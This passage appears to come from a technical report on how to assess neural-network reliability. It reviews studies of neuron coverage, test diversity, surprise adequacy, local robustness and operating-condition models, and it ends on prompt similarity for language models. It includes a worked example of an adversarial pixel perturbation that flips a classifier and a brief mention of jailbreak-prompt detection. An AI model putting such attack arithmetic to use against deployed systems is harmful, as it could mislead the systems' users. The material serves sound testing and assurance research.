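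Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage to existing methods of generating adversarial inputs. The resulting test sets exposed fewer errors, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers. This is strong evidence against raising neuron coverage for its own sake, but less informative about whether coverage could help compare test sets that were not built to achieve high coverage.

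In *Correlations Between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided search with gradient-based search, which calculates how to change each part of an input to increase the network's error. Gradient-based search found more errors, and retraining on its results improved the networks' robustness more. However, that retraining did not fix the errors coverage-guided search had found. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed both results with a larger network and more detailed images. Coverage may therefore lead testers to errors that gradient-based search misses.

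### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues ran the first large study that held the number of tests fixed. They used nine network-dataset pairs, covering handwritten digits, photographs, steering angles and spoken words. For each pair and each method of making adversarial inputs, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of adversarial inputs. The experiments took more than six months of computing.

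They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the test sets' coverage and their share of adversarial inputs. It is 1 if the test sets rank in the same order on both measures, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They called a correlation of at least 0.4 moderate.

The study included neuron coverage, multisection coverage, top-*k* coverage, boundary coverage and a one-sided version of it that counts only activations above the highest seen in training. Of the 145 correlations, 11 were 0.4 or higher and 19 were −0.4 or lower. A tester who chose the test set with the highest coverage would often have picked one with few adversarial inputs.

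The one-sided boundary criterion did best, but it reached a correlation of 0.4 in only 5 of its 29 cases. Multisection coverage reached it once and had a significant negative correlation in 13 cases. The results also depended on how the researchers altered the images. For one steering network, ordinary boundary coverage had a correlation of 0.43 when they blocked out parts of the picture and −0.67 when they changed the lighting. An assessor doesn't know in advance what kind of input will cause failures, so a criterion whose correlation changes sign is of little use.

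Chen and colleagues left the criteria based on MC/DC out of their main study because computing them takes so long, but ran a smaller test of one of them, sign-sign coverage. The test used VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, with one method of attack and 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Test sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.54). This was only one network and one attack, but the result doesn't support the idea that sign-sign coverage succeeds where simpler criteria fail.

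They also tested surprise coverage, which compares the activations from each test with those from the training data and measures the range of differences the tests cover. The better of its two versions had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairs, and about 0.9 for the digit-reading network LeNet-5. But the tester must choose an upper limit, beyond which an input counts as irrelevant, and nobody had published guidance on how to choose it. When the researchers lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations for LeNet-5 fell to between −0.23 and 0.08.

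The results on natural inputs matter most for estimating a failure rate in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues compared coverage with the share of natural inputs the network got wrong. Of the 61 correlations across all seven criteria, including both versions of surprise coverage, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative.

Part of the reason is that random test sets of the same size differ very little. LeNet-5 classified 98.7% of its test images correctly, so a random set of 1,000 would contain about 13 errors on average, and usually between 6 and 20. No criterion could predict that chance variation well. Coverage would therefore add almost nothing to an assessor's random sample from the operational profile, though the result does not rule out a relationship among test sets that people build in very different ways.

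### Coverage, diversity and distinct faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, asked whether coverage predicts how many different faults natural tests find. A neural network's errors don't come from a faulty line of code, so they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. To form the groups, they used VGG-16 to extract features from each misclassified image, added the correct label and the network's wrong answer, and clustered the results. For LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, 9,270 errors in the training and test data formed 85 clusters.

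They checked the clusters, which contained only images that the two original networks had got wrong, by retraining each network on most of the images from one cluster at a time. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to reflect, at least in part, why the networks fail, but the improvement on other clusters shows that the faults overlap.

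As an alternative to coverage, they tested geometric diversity, which measures how different the test images are from one another without running the network under test. If each row of a matrix *V* contains the features of one image, the diversity of the set is:

*G* = det(*VV*ᵀ)

The determinant is the square of the volume that the rows span. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1, it equals the squared sine of the angle between them. It is 0 for identical images, 0.03 for an angle of 10 degrees and 1 for a right angle. Adding a near-copy of an image already in the set therefore brings the determinant close to 0.

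The study used six combinations of network and image dataset and five test-set sizes, from 100 to 1,000, for a total of 30 configurations. For each configuration, the researchers drew 60 random test sets and correlated the sets' scores with the number of faults each set revealed.

| Measure | Configurations with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
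| Multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-*k* coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage, upper side only | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The seven coverage criteria together succeeded in 18 of 210 configurations. Chance alone would produce about five successes, so there may be a weak relationship, but no criterion showed it consistently.

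The result for geometric diversity is encouraging, particularly for outside assessors, who may not have access to a network's activations. But although the correlation was statistically significant in all 30 configurations, most of the correlations were around 0.3, so diversity explains only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking of the test sets. It is also surprising that all 30 were significant. With 60 test sets, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about two times in three, so roughly ten of the configurations should have missed it. Another team needs to repeat the experiment.

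The comparison may also favour diversity, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define the faults. They checked for one form of this problem by clustering all the test images, including those the network got right. Test sets that covered more of these clusters did not contain more faults, which somewhat reduces the concern.

In preliminary experiments, the team found no significant correlation between a test set's diversity or coverage and the share of wrong answers. A more diverse test set reveals more kinds of error, but not necessarily more errors. Diversity could help a developer choose which images to label and train on, but it doesn't help an assessor estimate how often the network fails, which still requires a random sample.

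### Transformer language models

Most of these experiments used images, and none tested a language model. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the criteria on language models built as transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million weights, to a version of LLaMA with 7 billion. Some, such as BERT, are encoders that read a text and classify it. Others, such as LLaMA, are decoders that write text one piece at a time, and T5 combines the two. The tasks included sorting news stories, judging whether film reviews were positive, deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, translating and summarising.

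The team chose to treat the outputs of two components in each transformer layer as neurons: the attention module, which combines information from different words, and the feed-forward network that follows it. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the words or word parts in the text. This keeps a long text from passing the thresholds just because it is long, but it can hide a very unusual activation from a single word, and that word might cause the failure.

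#### Errors compared with harmless noise

The main experiment separated the effect of a model's error from the effect of changing the text. For each model, the team started with 5,000 texts that it classified correctly. They made a noisy version of each text that did not change the model's answer, and an adversarial version that did. In one example, writing "Htow" for "How" made no difference, but writing "medicwne" for "medicine" made the model wrongly decide that two different questions meant the same thing.

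Adding adversarial texts to the originals raised coverage substantially on some criteria. For LLaMA, one set of attacks raised boundary coverage from 45% to 67.5%. But adding the noisy texts raised coverage nearly as much. The table gives the average increase in percentage points, first from noise and then from texts that caused errors. The last criterion in the table, causality-aware coverage, measures how many causal links between neurons in adjacent layers the tests reveal.

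| Criterion | Decoders: noise / errors | Encoders: noise / errors | Combined models: noise / errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| 100-multisection coverage | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues report that errors added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than noise across all criteria and settings. They also give 0.28 in their results section, and the entries in their table average about 0.23, but all three figures are tiny. So a tester who sees boundary coverage rise by 20 points can't tell whether the new texts contain 5,000 errors or none.

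Most of the differences in the table are statistically significant, so coverage does respond slightly to errors. But this response may come partly from how the team made the texts. Attack programs choose which words to change and keep going until the model's answer changes, so they may alter a text more heavily than random noise does.

NLC, the variance-based criterion, did worse. Its score fell when the team added adversarial texts, while the score from the version that ignores decreases rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither version showed a statistically significant difference between errors and noise.

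#### Varied and repetitive test sets

Coverage was much better at measuring variety. The team compared 5,000 different texts with two repetitive sets, both made from a small sample of those texts and many slightly altered copies. One repetitive set also had 5,000 texts, and the other had more. A good measure of variety should score the original set highest and the smaller repetitive set lowest.

On the classification tasks, coverage ranked the three sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations, compared with about five or six expected from guessing. With translation and summarising included, the total is 44 of 55. For LLaMA, boundary coverage was 45% for the varied texts, 36% for the larger repetitive set and 26% for the smaller one. Coverage therefore depended on more than the number of texts, since a larger set scored lower than a more varied one. Most of the wrong rankings came from NLC or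 from neuron coverage with a low threshold, which was close to 100% for all three sets.

This seems to contradict Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found a significant positive correlation between coverage and geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 configurations. The results probably differ because Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared random samples, which vary only slightly in diversity, while Ren and colleagues made test sets that varied enormously. Coverage can apparently detect a test set full of near-copies, but not small differences in diversity between reasonable test sets. A simple program that compares the texts could probably find the near-copies too, without access to the model.

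In the last comparison of test sets, the team varied the balance between categories, measuring coverage for 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For LLaMA, doubling the number of texts from one category raised boundary coverage from 31% to 33%, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two categories raised it to 45%. A tester who has labels can count the categories, so coverage would be most useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to send to a human reviewer.

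#### Using coverage to search for errors

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. Their program altered 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage without causing an error, the program kept it and altered it again. It generated 10,000 texts under each strategy.

| Strategy | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 | Added computing time |
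| --- | --- | --- |
| Random changes | 1,589 | none |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by upper boundary coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Combining the three criteria raised the share of texts that caused errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors, which could easily be chance. The paper's introduction gives the combined gain as 3.35%, but that figure does not match any of its results.

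Whether this is worthwhile depends on the speed of the random search, which the paper doesn't report. At its success rate of 15.89%, a random search would need about 2,900 more texts to find the same number of errors. It could generate and check those texts within the 265 seconds that the coverage calculations take if it handled more than about 11 a second. On translation and summarising, the combined guidance took over two hours of extra computing and lowered the quality score of the models' output by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

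Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage can help assess simple kinds of diversity but remains "largely a placebo for the core task of revealing adversarial errors". They found similar patterns in models from 110 million to 7 billion weights. The best models at the end of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and their serious failures rarely come from misspelled words. The study included no agents and no attempts to make a model follow hidden instructions, so anyone who wants to use coverage to find those failures would need new experiments.

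### Finding tests and flagging unusual inputs

Coverage can still guide a search for errors. A developer can check each error the search finds, so coverage only has to help often enough to justify the computing time. An assessor who stops testing because coverage is high has no similar way to check that decision.

Because noise has a large effect on boundary coverage, a monitor could also use this measure. A text that pushes many neurons beyond the range seen in training probably differs from the training data, and the system could send it to a person. Many of these texts would be harmless, like the question that began with "Htow". Zhou, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) that neuron coverage differs between ordinary prompts and jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training.

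Ren and colleagues released their code as LLMCoverageKit, and ADEPT (2026) is another recent tool for this kind of testing. Such tools make these measurements easier, which will help researchers run larger experiments. They do not make a coverage score a better predictor of failures.

### TEASMA fits the relationship for one network

An assessor doesn't have to assume that a score predicts how many faults a test set will find. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2024) describe a way to measure the relationship for a particular network in *TEASMA*. Their method works with any adequacy score, meaning a number that is supposed to show how thorough a test set is. It has four steps:

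1. Run the network on its training data, where the right answers are known, and group its errors into faults by clustering.
2. Draw many sets of inputs from the training data. For each set, calculate the adequacy score and the share of the faults that it detects.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the score, and check how accurate it is.
4. Calculate the score of the real test set and use the curve to predict the share of faults that it can detect.

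Suppose sets with a score of 0.6 detected about 80% of the faults in the training data. If the real test set also scores 0.6, the engineer can expect it to detect about 80% of the network's faults. If no curve fits the points in step 3, the engineer learns that the score is useless for this network, which they would have missed had they assumed that a higher score was better.

The team tried the method with a mutation score and two versions of surprise coverage, which measures how well the tests cover the range of possible inputs. To compute a mutation score, testers make copies of the network with small deliberate changes and count how many the tests can tell apart from the original. The mutation score gave the best predictions, with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. The distance version of surprise coverage had a typical error of about 17 points, although Aghababaeyan and colleagues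 had found no significant positive correlation between that version and faults in any of 30 configurations.

The number of tests could explain much of the difference. Larger sets both score higher and detect more faults, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared sets of equal size. If the sets in step 2 vary in size, an engineer should check whether the score predicts faults better than the number of tests does. If it doesn't, the engineer could count the tests instead.

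The method takes much more work than reading off a coverage score. The engineer needs access to the network and its labelled training data, and has to calculate the score for many sets of inputs. A mutation score also requires running those inputs through many altered copies of the network. The engineer has to repeat this work after retraining, because the curve applies only to the network used to produce it.

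It also assumes that the relationship in the training data holds for new inputs. This is hard to check when a network makes few errors on its training data. One network that Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied, which reads house numbers, got 151 of 73,257 training images wrong but 3,009 of 26,032 test images. A curve based on those 151 errors might miss most of the ways the network fails on new images.

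Even an accurate curve predicts only the share of faults that a test set detects, not how often the remaining faults cause failures. An engineer can use it to decide whether a test set is too weak to trust, but still needs to test directly on the operational profile to estimate the failure rate. The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because its training data is mostly ordinary text, which doesn't show whether a reply to a user would be safe.

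## Judging untested inputs by their similarity to tested ones

Tests can include only a tiny fraction of the inputs a system will receive, so an assessor must always draw conclusions about untested inputs. The assessor can do this statistically if the tests are a random sample from the operational profile. Conventional testers often rely on similarity too. If a program handles two inputs in the same way, a test of one also covers the other.

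### Equivalence classes and boundary values

A ticket machine that charges half price for anyone under 16 has two equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the program should handle alike. One contains ages 0 to 15 and the other contains ages 16 and up. A tester can choose one age from each class, because the specification and the code both treat all ages in a class alike.

Mistakes often occur at the edge of a class. If the programmer writes "16 or under" instead of "under 16", the machine charges only 16-year-olds the wrong fare, so tests at ages 9 and 40 still pass. Testers therefore add the boundary values, here 15 and 16.

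Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, point out that testing a few inputs from each class works perfectly only if the inputs in a class are interchangeable, so that if one fails, they all fail. Their example is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. The specification provides a class of isosceles triangles, but the program might wrongly print "equilateral" for some of them. To make the inputs in each class interchangeable, a tester would have to put those triangles in a class of their own, which requires already knowing about the fault. If the tester could instead prove that no such class exists, that would prove the program correct and make the tests unnecessary.

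Hamlet and Taylor also simulated programs whose inputs fell into classes with different failure rates. They compared random testing with the same number of tests spread over the classes. In their variations on an earlier model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective at finding a failure as testing by class. Classes helped most when the tester built them around code likely to fail, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the design.

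Equivalence classes help even less when every test passes. According to Hamlet and Taylor, passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails on fewer than about 1 in 25 uses. Passing 100 random tests would show roughly the same.

### Failing inputs that lie close together

Similarity could still be useful if failing inputs lie close together. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study by Knight and Paul Ammann of programs that process the coordinates of radar points, taken from the Knight and Leveson experiment. They varied two inputs at a time, kept the others fixed and plotted where each program failed. The failing inputs formed solid regions of very different sizes. On coordinates running from −40 to 40, they could plot one region with test points 0.2 apart, but another needed points a millionth apart.

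Ammann and Knight then took inputs that caused failures, moved every radar point slightly in a random direction and ran the program again. For four of the seven faults, a move of 0.001 avoided the failure almost every time. For another fault, the program still failed 87% of the time after a move of 0.1. A passing test 0.001 away from an untested input is therefore nearly worthless as evidence against some faults, though reassuring about others, and the tester doesn't know which kind the program contains.

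In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop also presents evidence for connected failure regions. He adds that if a system's inputs change gradually and at random, failure becomes less likely as the time since the last failure grows, because the inputs have probably moved away from the failure region. A long run without failures may therefore reflect where the inputs have been, and the system could fail when they drift elsewhere.

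Adaptive random testing spreads tests out to take advantage of clustering. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the example of a program with two inputs, *x* and *y*, that checks whether *x* + *y* is above 3 when it should check whether it is above 4. The failing inputs form a diagonal strip. If a test at (2.2, 2.2) passes, a second at (2.1, 2.1) is a poor choice because it is so close to the first. Their method draws ten random candidates and runs the one furthest from its nearest earlier test. On 12 small numerical programs with planted errors, it needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

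Arcuri and Briand (2011) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Adaptive random testing*. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs containing small deliberate changes. With the same number of tests, the adaptive method was only slightly better than random testing, and calculating the distances took so long that they considered the method impractical in most situations. They also criticised earlier studies for using programs that failed unreasonably often.

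The time spent computing distances would hardly matter for an AI agent that costs $168 per test. But the gain might still be small, and the tester would need a measure of distance that reflects how the agent fails. Spread-out tests also don't follow the operational profile, so the share of tests that fail no longer estimates the failure rate.

### Why similar inputs can get different answers from a network

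A neural network treats some classes of inputs alike, but it learns these classes during training, and nobody has a list of them. The label "cat" specifies the answer the network should give, but not whether the network handles cats on snow in the same way as cats on sofas. A tester can guess at the classes and test them separately, but cannot check the guess by reading a branch of the code. Retraining may also change the classes.

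Very small changes to an input can change the answer too. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) mentions the well-known case of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. Such adversarial examples are possible partly because a network adds up so many inputs.

A very simple classifier might take pictures of 784 pixels (28 by 28), each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "7" if the total is above zero and "1" otherwise. If a picture of a 7 scores 0.2 and has no pixels close to fully black or white, an attacker can change every pixel by 0.03, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003, but all 784 together lower it by about 0.235. The new score is about −0.035, so the classifier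 answers "1", although a person would barely notice the difference.

If the same changes of 0.03 go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.008. This is 28 times less (28 is the square root of 784). Random noise of this size would practically never change the answer. Networks with many layers are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in the same way.

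Failing inputs can cluster in neural networks as well. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites earlier findings that adversarial inputs occupy large connected regions rather than scattered pockets. An input close to a known failure therefore has a good chance of failing too. But an input close to a successful one may still fail, because a failing region can pass very near the successful one.

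The distance between two images' pixel values is also a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Suppose a picture of a 1 is a white stroke (pixel value 1) two pixels wide and 20 tall on a black background (pixel value 0). Moving the stroke two pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, which gives a straight-line distance of √80, or about 8.9. Adding a white bar two pixels high and eight long at the top turns the 1 into a 7 but changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. By this measure, the 7 is more similar to the original 1 than the shifted 1 is.

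### When a passing test covers its neighbours

Similarity would work if the tester knew how quickly the network's output can change. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of the right answer for input *x* minus the highest score of any wrong answer, so that the network is right when *s*(*x*) is positive. Suppose that *s* changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between inputs:

|*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

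If a test at *x* passes with margin *s*(*x*) = *m*, the score at *x*′ is at least *m* − *L* × the distance between *x* and *x*′. The score stays positive as long as that distance is less than *m*/*L*, so the network is right on every input within that range, provided the right answer is the same throughout. The tester must establish that condition separately.

For the simple classifier, let the distance be the largest change to any one pixel. Changing every pixel by 1 could move the total by 784 × 0.01, so *L* is 7.84. The picture that scored 0.2 keeps its classification under changes of up to 0.2/7.84, or about 0.0255 per pixel. The attacker's change of 0.03 was slightly above that limit.

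*L* is hard to find for a large network. A tester can calculate an upper limit by multiplying together limits calculated from each layer's weights, but the result is often far too high, which makes *m*/*L* too small to be useful. Exact methods can prove that a network is safe in a neighbourhood, but *Bounding the Black Box* notes that they become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. They also require the network's weights, which a developer may not share.

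Even a good value of *L* would leave far too many neighbourhoods to test. Suppose that each passing test covers every picture in which no pixel differs by more than 0.1. Five tests would cover a single pixel, at brightnesses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Covering every combination for 784 pixels takes:

5⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁵⁴⁸ tests

If each test covered brightness changes of up to 0.25 in every pixel, two brightnesses per pixel would be enough, but covering every combination would still take 2⁷⁸⁴ tests, or about 10²³⁶. A computer that had run a trillion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁹.

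### Real images fill a small part of the space

Nearly all of those 10⁵⁴⁸ pictures look like television static, and no user would send them. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its example is dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. Each picture has 4,096 pixels, but only five features vary: horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Dividing each feature into five sections gives 3,125 combinations to test, while dividing each pixel's range into five gives about 10²⁸⁶³.

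The hypothesis is a good reason not to let the covering calculation rule out testing, but the figure of 3,125 combinations is for a dataset that its makers built from five features. Nobody knows how many features describe street scenes. Twenty features with five sections each would already give about 95 trillion combinations.

Also, one test per combination would be enough only if the network gave the right answer throughout each section, and the tester would still need something like *m*/*L* to show that. Turning a shape by a few degrees could change the network's answer even though the image stays in the same section. An attacker can also use images outside the smaller space of realistic ones, so testing that space offers little reassurance about deliberate attacks.

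### Surprise adequacy

A tester can compare how the network responds to inputs instead of comparing their pixels. Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations are from those the network produced on its training data. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) expect unfamiliar inputs to cause more errors. They record the activations in a chosen layer and calculate the surprise in one of three ways.

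The likelihood version estimates how densely the training activations are packed around the new input's activations. If the estimated density is *d*, the surprise is −log *d*, which is high where training examples are rare.

For the distance version, the tester finds the nearest training example that the network put in the same class as the new input. Call the distance to it *a*. The tester then measures the distance *b* from that training example to the nearest one in any other class:

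surprise = *a* / *b*

An input with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 has a surprise of 0.25, so it is similar to the training examples. An input with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4 has a surprise of 1.5, so it is further from its own class than that class is from the neighbouring class. This version needs separate classes, so Kim and colleagues did not use it for steering angles.

The third version measures how far a new input's activations are from the mean of the training activations, adjusted for how the activations vary together. It is faster to calculate because the tester does not have to compare each new input with every training example.

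On the image classifiers that Kim and colleagues tested, accuracy fell as they added more surprising images, so surprise helps predict errors. They also used surprise to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, but the results depended heavily on the layer and the type of attack. They measured success by ROC-AUC, a score where 100% means perfect separation and 50% means guessing. Some combinations reached 100%, but for one attack on the digit-reading network, the score in the last hidden layer was 37.96% because the altered images were less surprising than the real ones. The deepest layer gave the best result in only 17 of 57 cases, so a tester cannot simply choose that layer.

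Simpler scores predict errors at least as well. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 32,200 networks and compared ways to rank inputs so that errors come first. DeepGini, a score that uses only the confidence the network assigns to each possible answer, beat both surprise and neuron coverage. The network's confidence in its chosen answer alone did about as well. Both scores also need far less computation. In one example with 60,000 training images, the distance version of surprise could need more than 98 gigabytes of memory. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, had already cut the time for such calculations by up to 97%, but reproduced only parts of the original results.

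In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) save 30 versions of a network during training, because a network can be confident in a wrong answer. They prioritize inputs on which the versions disagree and the final version is unsure. On average, this found errors earlier than the methods they compared it with. A developer can easily save these versions, but an outside assessor may never have access to them.

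All of these scores help a developer decide which inputs to label first, but they are less useful to an assessor. Suppose that a network fails on 1 in 1,000 uses, and that the most surprising tenth of inputs contains 90% of the failures. That ranking would be excellent, but the network would still fail on 1 in 9,000 of the remaining inputs. Showing that the failure rate on those inputs is no higher than that would take about 27,000 tests without a failure. A low surprise score cannot replace those tests unless someone has already measured how often the network fails on unsurprising inputs.

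### Combinations of conditions and learned features

A tester can also describe inputs by conditions that people understand, such as weather and time of day. The tester can then judge the tests by which combinations of conditions they include, as Kuhn and colleagues at NIST recommended.

Suppose a train's obstacle detector has ten such conditions with four values each. There are about a million combinations, but only 720 pairs of values, such as snow with darkness. Every test contains 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720. If a conventional program fails whenever it is both snowing and dark, one of those tests will expose the fault.

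A network is more likely to fail on only some snowy nights than on all of them. If it misses 1% of the people on the track in those conditions, a single test has a 99% chance of passing. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for each pair of conditions takes 2,995 tests per pair without a failure. Since each test counts towards 45 of the 720 pairs, that is at least 47,920 tests in total. The coverage figure is still useful because it exposes gaps that a developer can fill, such as a lack of pictures of snow at night.

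Dola and colleagues apply the same idea when nobody has listed the conditions. They train a separate network, called a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Doing this well requires the network to capture the features that vary in the training data. After a filter removes unrealistic images, the method divides each learned feature into sections and counts the combinations of sections that appear in the tests. Dola and colleagues report that test sets with higher coverage contained more inputs that exposed errors.

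Filtering out unrealistic images keeps static from counting toward coverage, whereas neuron-based criteria may count it. But the user decides how unusual an image must be before the filter rejects it. The filter might reject an image of a pedestrian in a carnival costume, even though the network under test might misclassify it. The autoencoder may also fail to learn an important feature, and a coverage score cannot reveal that.

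Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, use a similar measure. With *d* learned features and *k* sections per feature, it is:

coverage = (combinations that the tests reach) / *k*ᵈ

They place the divisions so that each section of a feature contains an equal share of the training data. Because the score does not depend on the network under test, the developer can keep it after retraining the network. In experiments with nine networks, the measure produced test sets that matched the expected mix of inputs better than those produced by neuron-based criteria, and were nearly as good at exposing failures. However, the effectiveness of all the criteria depended strongly on the dataset, the network and the settings. An assessor therefore can't apply a coverage target that worked for one system to another.

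### Probabilities for the operating conditions

Combination coverage gives rare and common conditions equal weight, so it is unsuitable for estimating a failure rate. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%.

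Wiesbrock's solution is to describe the operating conditions in a structured list and attach probabilities to them. For an automatic train, the list covers conditions such as weather, track, signals and people. Experts estimate the overall probability of each value and describe how the conditions depend on one another, for instance that warm weather is more likely in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. A tester can use these probabilities to draw test cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many are needed for a given failure rate and confidence level.

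The model can also make old tests more useful. The first tester could weight the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions and get 90.7% without running new tests. But the figure for dogs would come from only 100 pictures, so its margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

This is probably the most useful of these methods for an assessor, because it supplies the operational profile that direct testing needs. It does not reduce the number of random tests needed, and its results depend on the experts' probabilities. If the experts underestimate by half how often people cross the track in fog, the tests will include half as many of those cases as they should. Anything missing from the list, such as a fallen hot-air balloon, is not tested. An assessor can compare the model with records from real journeys, but may not have enough records to check the rarest combinations.

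### Local robustness estimates

A tester who cannot prove that a neighbourhood is safe can instead estimate how often the network fails within it. RoMA does this by making random changes to one input and extrapolating from the network's confidence in wrong answers. *Bounding the Black Box* also describes an extension, gRoMA, that covers a whole category of inputs. gRoMA draws random examples from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly and averages the results.

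An assessor could weight such estimates by the operational profile:

failure rate from small changes = sum over conditions of (share of use × local failure probability)

Suppose that 90% of a camera's use is in clear weather, where its local failure probability is 2 in 100,000. Another 9% is in rain, where the probability is 10 in 100,000, and 1% is in snow, where it is 500 in 100,000. The overall failure probability, weighted by use, is 7.7 in 100,000. Snow contributes 5 of the 7.7 despite being only 1% of use, so the assessor knows that more testing in snow would help most.

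But this is only part of the failure rate, because gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies 1 in 1,000 unaltered images, the overall failure rate is about 1.08 in 1,000. Nearly all of those failures are errors that the local estimate leaves out, so the assessor still needs direct tests to measure them.

The average can also take a great many examples to pin down. gRoMA calculates its margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any set of scores between 0 and 1. For a margin of *ε* at 95% confidence, the number of examples is:

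*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2*ε*²)

A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,000 examples. A margin of 1 in 10,000 takes about 184 million, while direct testing would need 29,956 tests without a failure to support a claim of that size. A method that accounted for how little the scores vary could need far fewer examples, but it would have to allow for rare examples with much higher failure probabilities.

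Finally, these estimates cover random changes, such as sensor noise, but not deliberate attacks. Random changes of 0.03 would practically never make the simple classifier mistake the 7 for a 1. Its estimated failure probability would therefore be close to zero, even though an attacker who knew the weights could cause this error every time.

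## Similar prompts and realistic tests for language models

Suppose a tester has checked that the coding assistant safely handles the request "Delete the log files older than 30 days on the test server." The tester wants the result to apply to similar requests too. For text, "similar" could mean that two prompts share most of their words, mean the same thing, set the same kind of task or produce similar activations in the model.

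### One request and four variants

The table compares four other requests with the original. The overlap is the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter request.

| Request | Word overlap | Same meaning? | Same task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Delete the log files older than 30 days on the live server" | 92% | No | Yes |
| "List the log files older than 30 days on the test server" | 92% | No | No |
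| "Please clear out any logs on the test machine that are over 30 days old" | 42% | Yes | Yes |
| "Remove every temporary image from the staging folder" | 13% | No | Yes |

The first two requests have the same overlap with the original, but one is harmless and the other could destroy a customer's data. The only request that means the same as the original shares fewer than half of its words.

Comparing activations may not help. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites earlier work that found that language models, by default, group prompts internally by wording rather than meaning. If the coding assistant does this, its activations for the tested request will be closer to those for the live-server request than to those for the paraphrase. A score such as surprise adequacy could then rate the dangerous request as familiar.

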